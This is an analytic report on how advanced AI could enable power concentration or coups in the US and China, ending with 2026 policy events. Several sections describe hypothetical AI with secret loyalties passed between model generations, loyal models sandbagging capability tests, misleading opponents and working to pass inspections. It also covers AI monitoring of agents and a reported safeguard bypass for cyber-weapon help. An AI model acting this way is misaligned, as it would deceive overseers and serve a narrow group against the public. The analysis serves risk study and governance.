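# How AI could concentrate power in the United States and in China: which actors, and at which stage

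## What it takes to concentrate power with AI, and why the order of events matters

Power concentration means that a person or small group gains control over a state or an economy, and others can no longer check or reverse that control. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make this easier, because governing a country has always required many people's cooperation, and AI may come to do their work. The concern is greatest for the United States and China, the leading countries in AI. American private companies build the most capable AI models, and control over those models may later pass to the federal government. In China, the Communist Party and the state under it have from the start supervised AI developers, or "labs", meaning the companies and institutes that train the most capable models. This difference in starting point may affect who is best placed to take power, and when.

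### Power concentration, coups and the people who might attempt them

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber in treating power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. They say extreme AI-driven power concentration requires an actor to acquire power through AI, use it to disempower most people, and entrench the result so that nobody can contest or reverse it. A company with a commanding lead in AI has completed only the first of these steps, and others can still check its power as long as a court could break it up or a rival could catch up.

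An AI-enabled coup is a narrower concept than power concentration. It is an illegitimate seizure of state power, by one person or a small group, that relies on advanced AI. A coup can be a step towards power concentration without completing it. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, so whoever captures one may still be far from controlling the others. Power can also concentrate without a coup. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, drew attention to gradual dynamics as well as deliberate power grabs.

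The people best placed to concentrate power with AI are company leaders, heads of state, and military and security officials. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, identifies nearly the same groups. In a military coup, officers use troops to seize power, usually within days. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on the office from inside by packing courts and legislatures with loyalists. Davidson gave Venezuela as the fullest example in a podcast interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). It was a fairly healthy democracy in the middle of the twentieth century and was widely considered authoritarian by 2020, but no single day marked the change. A corporate coup would come from the leaders of an AI company. Davidson called this more speculative because there are few precedents, and most involve rich American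 firms in very poor countries.

All of these routes have so far required the cooperation of other people. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as a coordination problem. Soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so plotters try to convince each unit that the others have already joined them, which is why they capture radio stations. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest believes the coup has already succeeded. Afterwards, the new rulers still need the country to function. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that faced such wide dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic government. With sufficiently capable AI, plotters would need to win over fewer soldiers beforehand and keep the support of fewer civil servants and workers afterwards.

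### Three risk factors

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues identified three ways advanced AI could raise the risk of a coup. Their examples are invented, and the systems they discuss are far more capable than those that existed then.

**Singular loyalty** describes AI systems that someone has openly built to obey one leader above the law or the institution. In one scenario, a military under pressure from a foreign rival rushes to replace soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some situations, even though nobody conspired to make them do so.

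**Secret loyalty** is a hidden disposition, deliberately put into an AI system, to serve one person or group. For example, a chief executive could tell the AI systems that already do his company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could then do the same to the next, until one of them runs military equipment. Davidson and colleagues mean a system that flexibly pursues its controller's interests, which is much harder to build than a "trojan", a fixed odd behaviour that a rare input sets off. The basic idea has some experimental support, because researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But those deceptions were simple and easy to discover, and in 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. They say it is an open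 question whether detection will keep up with concealment.

**Exclusive access** means that a few people can use AI capabilities that nobody else can match. A head of state might be the only politician with a huge AI workforce for campaign strategy, persuasion and legal analysis, and use it to win landslides and dismantle constitutional safeguards. To estimate how large such a workforce could be, Davidson and colleagues take a projection that the largest AI company will have about 10²³ operations per second of computing power by 2030, and divide it by estimates of what a human brain uses, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-equivalent copies. The estimate is very rough, but even a million copies would be a very large staff for one person to command.

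Singular loyalty and secret loyalty lead to a coup only once governments or armed forces have deployed the AI. Exclusive access doesn't require such deployment, because whoever has it can use the AI from outside those institutions. In the report's secret build-out scenario, the government tries to break up a company, and its chief executive orders the company's automated factories to produce a swarm of small drones.

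It is unclear how much a group could achieve with exclusive access alone. Davidson told Filan that the most obvious use for it would be to get loyal AI systems into the army and the bureaucracy, through better political strategy or better concealment. To argue that a group could seize power without that step, one has to assume much more about what superintelligent AI could invent and build with little physical infrastructure. So deployment inside institutions matters for most of the plausible routes, including those that start with exclusive access. Davidson thinks it would be enough for only a tenth of an automated army to be secretly loyal to the plotters, if the other nine tenths defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

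### Means, motive and opportunity

Means, opportunity and motive, the three questions of a criminal investigation, are a convenient way to compare these actors. Means are the AI systems, armed force, money and legal authority a person could use. Opportunity is whether the person could use them before anyone able to intervene finds out or becomes willing to act. Motive is whether the person would want to use them.

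Company leaders and heads of state differ sharply in how easily they could get exclusive access to advanced AI and make it loyal to them. A company's leaders have exclusive access by default, because the newest model exists inside the company before anyone outside can use it, whereas a head of state would have to intervene in its development. Loyalty is easier for a head of state to secure. A president can argue in public that military AI ought to obey the commander-in-chief, and may have supporters and some legal arguments. A chief executive has no such claim to an army's loyalty and would have to hide the AI's loyalty to him, perhaps for years, from tests that do not exist yet.

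Motive is the hardest to assess. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would seize power if they could. They think the most plausible plotter at first wants much less than a coup, and that the reasons could include an ideology or a belief that disaster will follow if someone else seizes power first. They also expect that many people would consider seizing power only if an easy chance came up. Motive therefore depends partly on opportunity, and a leader's present good intentions are weak evidence of what the same leader would do with an army of obedient machines, so the comparison between the two countries has to rest mainly on means and opportunity.

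An actor does not need to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to reliably do what people intend, before using AI to concentrate power. A leader who wrongly believes his AI systems are loyal might still stage a coup with them, and it might succeed until they turned on him. He would be less likely to try if the misalignment were obvious.

### Three stages and two clocks

The available means of concentrating power depend on what AI can do. The table divides AI's capabilities into three provisional stages for comparing actors. The stages imply no dates, and AI may never reach the later ones.

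| Stage | What AI does | Who can still refuse or raise the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Assistance | Speeds up human work, while people still do or direct most of it | Developers' staff, officials, soldiers, workers |
| 2. Research automation | Does most of the work of building better AI | Officials, soldiers and workers, but few people inside the developer |
| 3. Institutional replacement | Replaces most staff in government, the armed forces and the economy | Very few people anywhere |

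In the assistance stage, AI can already help with propaganda, surveillance or hacking, but a plotter still needs many human accomplices. In the research automation stage, AI replaces the people who could witness loyalties being built into AI systems. Research automation could also widen exclusive access, since a developer whose AI improves its own successor may pull far ahead of its competitors. But 80,000 Hours lists several reasons why power could stay distributed, including that the feedback loop may fizzle and let the laggards catch up, and that strong commercial competition could keep good models available to everyone. Singular loyalty becomes most dangerous in the institutional replacement stage, when a secret loyalty introduced during research automation could reach the army.

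The stages can overlap or come out of order. An army in a hurry might field large numbers of autonomous weapons while human researchers still do most of the work at the labs. Davidson thinks a head of state could use such weapons to carry out a coup without a brilliant AI strategist, because the strategy would be obvious.

Alongside progress through the stages, a second timeline tracks who controls the AI. Control includes the ability to order a new model, use it before release, and change its instructions. It also includes release authority, the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model becomes available. In the United States, companies have held release authority. The 2026 essay *mythos and ai enabled coups* objects that whichever lab builds the most capable model decides who gets it, without clear rules or democratic accountability. The handover, if it comes, is the transfer of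 effective control from American companies to the federal government.

An actor's peak risk is the stage at which that actor is most likely to succeed in concentrating power. It depends on the order of events, such as whether a developer automates its research before or after the government takes control. Suppose an American developer automates its research while no official can see its internal systems. For some months, its leaders would have the best AI in the world and few human witnesses, and any secret loyalties they planted in the models would remain when the government adopted them. If the government had instead taken control a year earlier, the president or the officials running the project would get first use of the same technology, on top of the legal authority they already have. Davidson and colleagues note that close state control could make senior officials AI executives in all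 but name, and those officials could then plant secret loyalties too. If the government took control very late, it would take charge of systems already in use throughout its own departments, with no reliable way to find out whether they have secret loyalties, or to whom.

### The American path and the Chinese path

On the American path, private companies lead through the assistance stage and possibly into research automation. Meanwhile, the federal government may gradually gain influence through soft nationalisation, in which state control over privately owned developers grows without a transfer of ownership. This could stop short of a handover or lead to one. Even a formal handover doesn't guarantee that the government gains actual control, and it could leave the labs' leaders with more power than before. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI automates AI research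 in 2029, and the government, afraid of China, folds all American development into a classified project under a council of officials and lab executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2035, the executives of Apex and one other company can steer every major decision, because everything the other members read has passed through their software.

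In China, state control over AI developers is already well advanced, so what remains to change is mostly the capability of AI itself. The Party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government, courts and armed forces it directs) practises state steering, which means it directs firms through licences, procurement, computing resources and Party channels without owning them. A Chinese developer can still be first to a new capability and know more about it than any official does. But its leaders are less likely to have a long period of independence in which to exploit that lead, so the contest over advanced AI would probably take place largely within the Party-state, between the top leader and the officials, officers and security chiefs who carry out his orders.

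### What "seizing power" means in each country

Seizing power in the United States means taking it from elected institutions and the courts that check them. A president who ignored a court ruling or dissolved Congress would be publicly breaking the legal order, even if observers argued for years about exactly when the coup was complete.

An authoritarian ruler has much less of this to overthrow, but his need for other people limits him. Stead and Hobbs write that heads of state have historically relied on a ruling coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might challenge them. If loyal AI systems could do the coalition's work, the ruler could impose his will directly, which Stead and Hobbs call "unitary leadership". He would not have seized any new office, and he might not have broken any law. Davidson similarly told Filan that an executive coup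 in China might amount to "cementing the system that already exists". Although it is a stretch to call such a change a coup, it still counts as power concentration because it removes the last people who could have checked or replaced him.

The two meanings describe successive steps in one sequence. An American president who had defeated Congress and the courts would still depend on the generals and party allies who helped him do it, and Davidson and colleagues expect that he could then replace them with AI as well. A Chinese leader starts near that second step. Davidson thinks rulers of already autocratic countries such as China and Russia have covered at least half the distance, and he rates the risk of an executive coup there as very large "in the fullness of time". He offers no calculation for this estimate, which concerns only how likely a coup is. An American coup would destroy more,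 because the United States has more checks and balances to lose.

People other than the ruler could also gain power in an authoritarian state. A Chinese general or security chief who got control of the machines meant to protect the leader could use them to remove him in a coup.

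## What leaders of American AI companies could do before the state steps in

The leader of an American AI company commands no troops and has no legal authority over anyone outside the firm, so he would have to take state power through the AI his company builds. Davidson and colleagues describe a route with four steps. First, AI takes over the company's research from staff who might object. Second, a few executives keep the strongest models for themselves. Third, each generation of models passes a hidden loyalty to the next. Finally, the government and the armed forces buy the compromised systems. There is no public evidence that anyone has attempted this, and the argument concerns AI much more capable than any that existed in 2026.

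### From an automated lab to a compromised army

At present an executive can't change a model's loyalties alone. Training a prominent model takes many engineers, and any of them could refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. To do without them, the executive would need an obedient AI that can do nearly all of the research, including deciding what to try next. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company building such a system without anyone planning a coup. In their scenario, a lab trains an AI to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers argue successfully that these would harm productivity. Making the next model loyal to an executive may be legal, and if it is, the system would do it when told to.

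This step fails if AI still needs people for the hardest parts of the research, or if the company has trained its models to refuse to tamper with their successors, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. Removing the researchers is also visible, because people who lose access to work they used to do will notice, even if they don't know the reason.

A chief executive would have exclusive access to the strongest models only if his company led its competitors and few people inside it could use them. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, and cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Employees have been able to use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety restrictions, but companies will probably narrow that access as the models become more dangerous. A chief executive could demand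 an exemption from the restrictions and monitoring, arguing that it would make him more productive or reduce the company's legal liability, but he would get it only if the people running the company's security gave in. He could also direct more of the company's computing power to his own projects. He would lose his advantage if a competitor caught up.

With this access, the executive could have the AI systems doing the research pass a secret loyalty to himself from each model to the next. A loyal model could deliberately do badly in capability tests, so that outsiders underestimated the company's lead, and it could give his opponents misleading advice. But the loyalty would have to survive new training and new tests in every generation. If it had a 90% chance of passing undetected into each new model, to use an invented figure, it would have about a 59% chance of getting through five generations.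 The real odds could be better for him if each model hid the loyalty more skilfully than the last, or much worse because auditors who found it in one generation would know to look for it in the others.

The executive would gain an army only if the government put AI in charge of one. The armed forces would have to field weapons that can act without soldiers, use this company's models to design or run them, and fail to detect the models' loyalty to the executive during inspection. Davidson and colleagues worry that a company far ahead of the rest could become both the main supplier and the only organisation with the expertise to check its products. An inspection at the time of purchase might come too late, because the models inside the company could already be working to pass it. Governments can make this much harder by using several independent developers for military AI and dividing command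 over it, so that no single person controls enough for a coup.

Someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take control of military systems without building a hidden loyalty into them. If one company's AI designed most of these systems in a hurry, many of them might share the same weaknesses, so the attacker could take over many at once. This would still require the military to have a large automated force, and the attacker to have a technical lead big enough to defeat the military's defences.

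### How much of the research AI did in 2026

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on automated research. In September 2026, it said that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. (The Business Times, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March.) The company used a scale that runs from AL0, for no AI involvement, to AL5, for full autonomy, at which AI would find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution by itself. "Leads" is AL4, at which AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. AI either collaborated with people or led in more than 90% of the work, and none of the work reached AL5.

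Anthropic was still in the assistance stage by this measure, but it was moving quickly towards research automation. The index is a prototype that the company built from Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders can do little to check it. It also measures the share of all work that AI leads, which could differ from the share of important work that AI leads.

Researchers from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80%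 of the acceleration to the use of AI, but said this number was very uncertain.

METR also concluded that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon. Whether AI still needs people to direct it matters greatly to a would-be plotter, because those people can see what it is doing, even if it doubles the speed of research.

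Staff's own estimates of their productivity are much higher but much less reliable. gentic.news reported that in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent put output with the model Claude Mythos Preview at about four times the normal level. By October, users of the best internal model gave estimates averaging around 12 times in informal Slack polls, which METR regarded as very weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a low-confidence guess that AI was speeding up staff's work by a factor of only about 1.55. Even a real fourfold gain would not mean that the company could do without its researchers.

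Anthropic's hiring shows no sign that it is trying to reduce the number of employees who could object to its leaders' decisions. The company tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, although juniors fell from 21% to 14% of its technical staff after early 2025, and from 27% to 9% of new technical hires. By August 2026, AI agents were working six times as many hours as the employees who directed them. They also spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to reply, as Business Today reported in *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Anthropic has said that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review of that code as the new bottleneck. More people can therefore object, but each of them sees a smaller share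 of the work.

Anthropic increasingly relies on AI to monitor AI. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Mint reported that a separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of these reach a human. These monitors might also catch an executive's tampering, if he couldn't exempt his own work from them. Davidson and colleagues therefore call for information security that holds against senior executives as well as outsiders.

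### Models the public cannot use

In 2026, Anthropic gave its own staff and chosen partners access to Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. The model's cybersecurity capabilities had alarmed many people, which gave the company a safety reason for doing so. Davidson and colleagues had predicted in 2025 that developers would keep their most dangerous capabilities from the public for this kind of reason. Even when a company has a good reason to withhold a model, it still decides who can use it.

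Mythos Preview also appears to have been an unusually large advance. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that Anthropic made about as much progress in two months as would normally take half a year, and discusses whether this was a temporary jump or the start of a faster trend. Letting partners use the model made its capabilities less exclusive, since outsiders could see what it could do and use it for their own defence. But the partners had no control over what Anthropic's staff used internally or which model came next.

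METR's assessment gives some idea of how far the public can lag behind AI companies. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that were still unreleased when METR published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, so Model 2 had gone unreleased for at least three months. If Anthropic's progress really had doubled in speed, three months would bring about as much improvement as six months did before. The same delay therefore leaves the public further behind in capability as research accelerates.

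People who test only public models can miss the difference that unreleased models make. Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's comparable figure was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and Infobae reported that it was higher because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic's figure falls within METR's interval, so the unreleased models make only a modest difference.

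A lead of a few months also falls well short of the situation in the coup scenarios. In 2026 Anthropic as a whole, rather than one person, had exclusive access to these internal models. Many employees used them, and nothing suggests that the company reserved them for a handful of executives.

### Who could stop a company leader

Competing developers are the most obvious check on an AI executive's power, because an executive can't rely on having better weapons, hackers or strategists if another company has a similar model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the top American companies' scores in March 2026 on the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Under the usual Elo formula, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that people would prefer its model only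 about 53% of the time. The scores are good evidence of close competition among public chatbots, but they are weaker evidence about hacking or AI research and don't cover models that companies keep to themselves.

Automating AI research could let one company pull ahead, or leave the companies as close as they are now if they all accelerate at about the same rate. METR assessed only Anthropic, so its assessment can't show which is happening. OpenAI has its own automation programme and aims to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance the field. To preserve the check that closely matched companies place on one another, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties and spreading data centres across democratic countries.

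Employees have considerable leverage as long as the company needs them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The staff sided with the chief executive, but they had leverage only because OpenAI couldn't run without them. Employees can also warn the public. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic in September 2026 with a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A fully automated lab would have few employees left who could put pressure on its leaders or warn the public.

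Boards can dismiss a chief executive, but the dismissal may not last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Directors depend on the chief executive and his managers for most of what they know about the company's models. A board with no technical staff of its own would probably learn that a model had a secret loyalty only if an employee or an auditor told it.

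Outside auditors had more access in 2026 than before. Anthropic gave METR what METR called "unprecedented access to internal data", and plans to embed evaluators from several organisations with access comparable to its own employees'. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though developers let it use their models for free. That access let METR compare Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and METR concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

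Anthropic could still decide what the public saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement, and METR can see only what a company agrees to show it.

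Audits can also arrive late. In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report left out how much AI could speed up the work before fully automating it. The report and the review covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. As METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, they did not apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's researchers had been using since at least March.

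None of these assessments tested for secret loyalties, which would require a different and more intrusive audit. Davidson and colleagues say auditors would ideally examine the model's internal workings, its training data, the code that produced both and the full history of changes to that code. Even then, auditors might miss a loyalty if their own AI tools were much weaker than the company's.

Cloud providers have a cruder form of control. They can cut off a developer that rents their computers, and a plotter would need a great deal of computing power. But even if a provider can see how much computing power a customer is using, it can't easily tell whether a training run is adding a hidden loyalty. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so no outside provider could cut its leaders off.

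The state's monopoly on force is the strongest check on company leaders as long as soldiers are human. Police can arrest an executive, and officials can shut down a data centre. Davidson told Filan that American military personnel are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues, which makes it very hard for even a president to get their help with a coup. An executive with no place in the chain of command would find it harder still. But this check works only if officials know there is something to stop. Most information about AI's risks has come from the companies themselves, and KSL reported that President Trump's administration has encouraged them to police their own safety.

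### Whether company leaders peak during research automation

Company leaders' opportunity to concentrate power might peak while AI research is being automated, because they could then act most secretly, with their largest lead in knowledge and the fewest human witnesses. Officials might not realise how quickly things had changed. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop identified automated AI research as a possible source of "major strategic surprise". They disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios were, and some saw AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

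Evidence from 2026 supports part of this argument. Progress inside one leading company had accelerated, the public could not use its best models, and outsiders needed months of special access to measure the change. But the argument depends crucially on human witnesses disappearing, and they had not.

A company leader at this stage still has no army. He could try to build one in secret or hack someone else's, but both would require far more AI and industrial capacity than automated research alone would provide. A developer might automate its research and still be only a few months ahead of three competitors, each of which could expose it or help the government respond. That lead might bring an enormous advantage if progress became explosive, but it probably wouldn't be enough to defeat a state if progress only doubled or tripled in speed.

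Evidence about motive is also thin. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow its improvement of AI models and for outside evaluators to work inside the leading labs. Altman supported the proposal for evaluators. These positions suggest some willingness to accept scrutiny, but both men took them publicly while their companies depended on thousands of people, and their successors might not share them.

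Company leaders probably have their best opportunity to plant a secret loyalty in AI systems during research automation. But unless the company gains an overwhelming technical lead, its leader would be most likely to succeed in taking power later, in the institutional replacement stage, after the armed forces depended on the compromised systems. A leader who had planted nothing by then would be much weaker, because the government would have its own powerful AI and the legal authority to command it.

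## How control could pass from American companies to the federal government

In 2026, the federal government gained some access to companies' strongest AI models before release and showed that it could force one off the market. It relied on executive orders, existing laws and voluntary agreements, and the companies stayed in private hands.

### The forecasts of 2024

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. He thought a start-up could not handle superintelligence safely, and that officials would reach the same conclusion as AI improved. He thought the companies might join more or less voluntarily and end up working with the Pentagon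 as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and he didn't expect the government simply to confiscate the labs.

In *Soft Nationalization*, published that August, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis forecast a more gradual shift. They expected the federal government to combine many policy tools and tighten its control as the risks grew.

It is too early to call Aschenbrenner wrong, because his dates have not arrived, but events up to December 2026 fit soft nationalisation better than his forecast. Sam Altman said in March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", and his company might be among the first that such a project absorbed. According to Futurism, he added that a government project didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory.

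*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay in the foreign-policy journal The Cairo Review, describes the most plausible American path as an escalation in four steps. Officials first learn what the companies are building, then require government permission for some releases, and later draw the companies into defence and intelligence work. The fourth step, outright seizure, is a last resort if the earlier steps fail or a crisis strikes. In practice the steps have overlapped. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic over military use three months before the president signed an order on early access to models.

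### Visibility: the order of 2 June

Officials can't control a model they don't know about. In 2023, President Biden made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. In January 2025, President Trump told officials to undo Biden's AI rules, as Klare recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026).

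The administration changed course after Anthropic revealed how well Claude Mythos Preview could find flaws in software. By early May 2026, the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the strongest new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Newsday reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the eventual order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

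AI companies and investors influenced the order before Trump signed it. He had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May, with a review period of up to 90 days. He cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called to argue that such a long review would slow American labs in their competition with China, as Buntz reported in *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (2026). Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

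*Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an order reproduced in the policy database AGORA, sets up a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Nothing in the order may be read as authorising a mandatory licence for new models.

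Officials can therefore decide which models to classify as covered and can influence who gets early access, but developers still decide whether to take part. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the order nonetheless creates a lasting system for review, and The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access whether or not the law requires it. A developer that depends on officials for contracts, electricity permits and export approvals might find a voluntary request hard to refuse.

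The order would do little to expose a chief executive who was planting a secret loyalty in a model. The review takes place in a set period before a planned release, so a model that a company keeps for its own researchers might never be reviewed. The classified test covers hacking ability, not hidden loyalties. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the policy as focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than broader AI safety.

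Outsiders also have few ways to check how officials use their access. The order gave agencies 60 days to design the review framework. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was still asking the administration to publish the framework so that Congress could see how the reviews worked before legislating (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

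### Conditional permission: the withdrawal of Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration took a popular model off the market. Anthropic had just launched Fable 5, the publicly available version of its more restricted Mythos 5. Officials first tried and failed to persuade the company to pause the release, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so by midnight it had disabled both models for everyone, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

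The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department normally publishes a new rule and invites comments, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter that requires a licence immediately. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

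It is unclear whether the law reaches that far. A model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it, are clearly technology that a company could export. But Fable's users received only answers to the questions they sent to Anthropic's servers, not the weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog treats it as unsettled whether such an exchange exports anything. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted whether existing law covered it.

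The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Sacks, by then a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and get help with a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The evidence behind the government's account was not public, so an outsider can't tell which account is closer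 to the truth.

The Commerce Department had final authority over whether Fable could stay on the market, but it relaxed its position within three weeks. A second letter, on 26 June, let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

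Giving the government early access had not protected Anthropic from this. The company had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with American and British officials before the launch. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, objects that the government took less than 24 hours after another company's complaint to disable a model it had already reviewed and cleared. Developers therefore can't treat a successful review as permission, because officials can change their minds without having to meet any published standard.

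The evidence does not fully support Transformer's conclusion that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and a single order against one company is not a licensing system. The order was also aimed at foreigners, so a developer that could verify its customers' nationality might have kept serving Americans. But companies had reason to consult officials more closely after June. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems, which would give the government more control over releases than the Fable order did.

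Two days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had called for mandatory testing of models by qualified outsiders, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out. He thought the government should be able to block deployments that posed unacceptable risks, but he also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. Rozenshtein similarly argues that Congress needs to set standards and a defined process if Washington is going to switch models on and off. Such a statute would give the state more formal power over releases than it has now, but leave individual officials less discretion in using it.

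### Operational integration: the Pentagon and the NSA

Once the armed forces depend on a company's AI, officials want to control how it behaves as well as when it is released. Anthropic, for example, had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading developer to put its models on classified networks. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon demanded that it allow "all lawful use".

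Anthropic said in February 2026 that the department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its restrictions, and had also threatened to ban it as a risk to the military's supply chain. Amodei observed that the first threat treated Claude as essential to national security and the second as a danger. Under the Act, a president can make a company put defence orders ahead of its other business and can direct how scarce goods and services are allocated. Using the Act to make a developer retrain a model, or supply one without restrictions the developer considers necessary, would be new and legally uncertain. If courts allowed this, the president could decide what a private company's AI will do without the government owning any of the company.

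The administration chose the ban, which Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February. Hegseth issued a formal determination on 3 March. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in work for the department. Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed.

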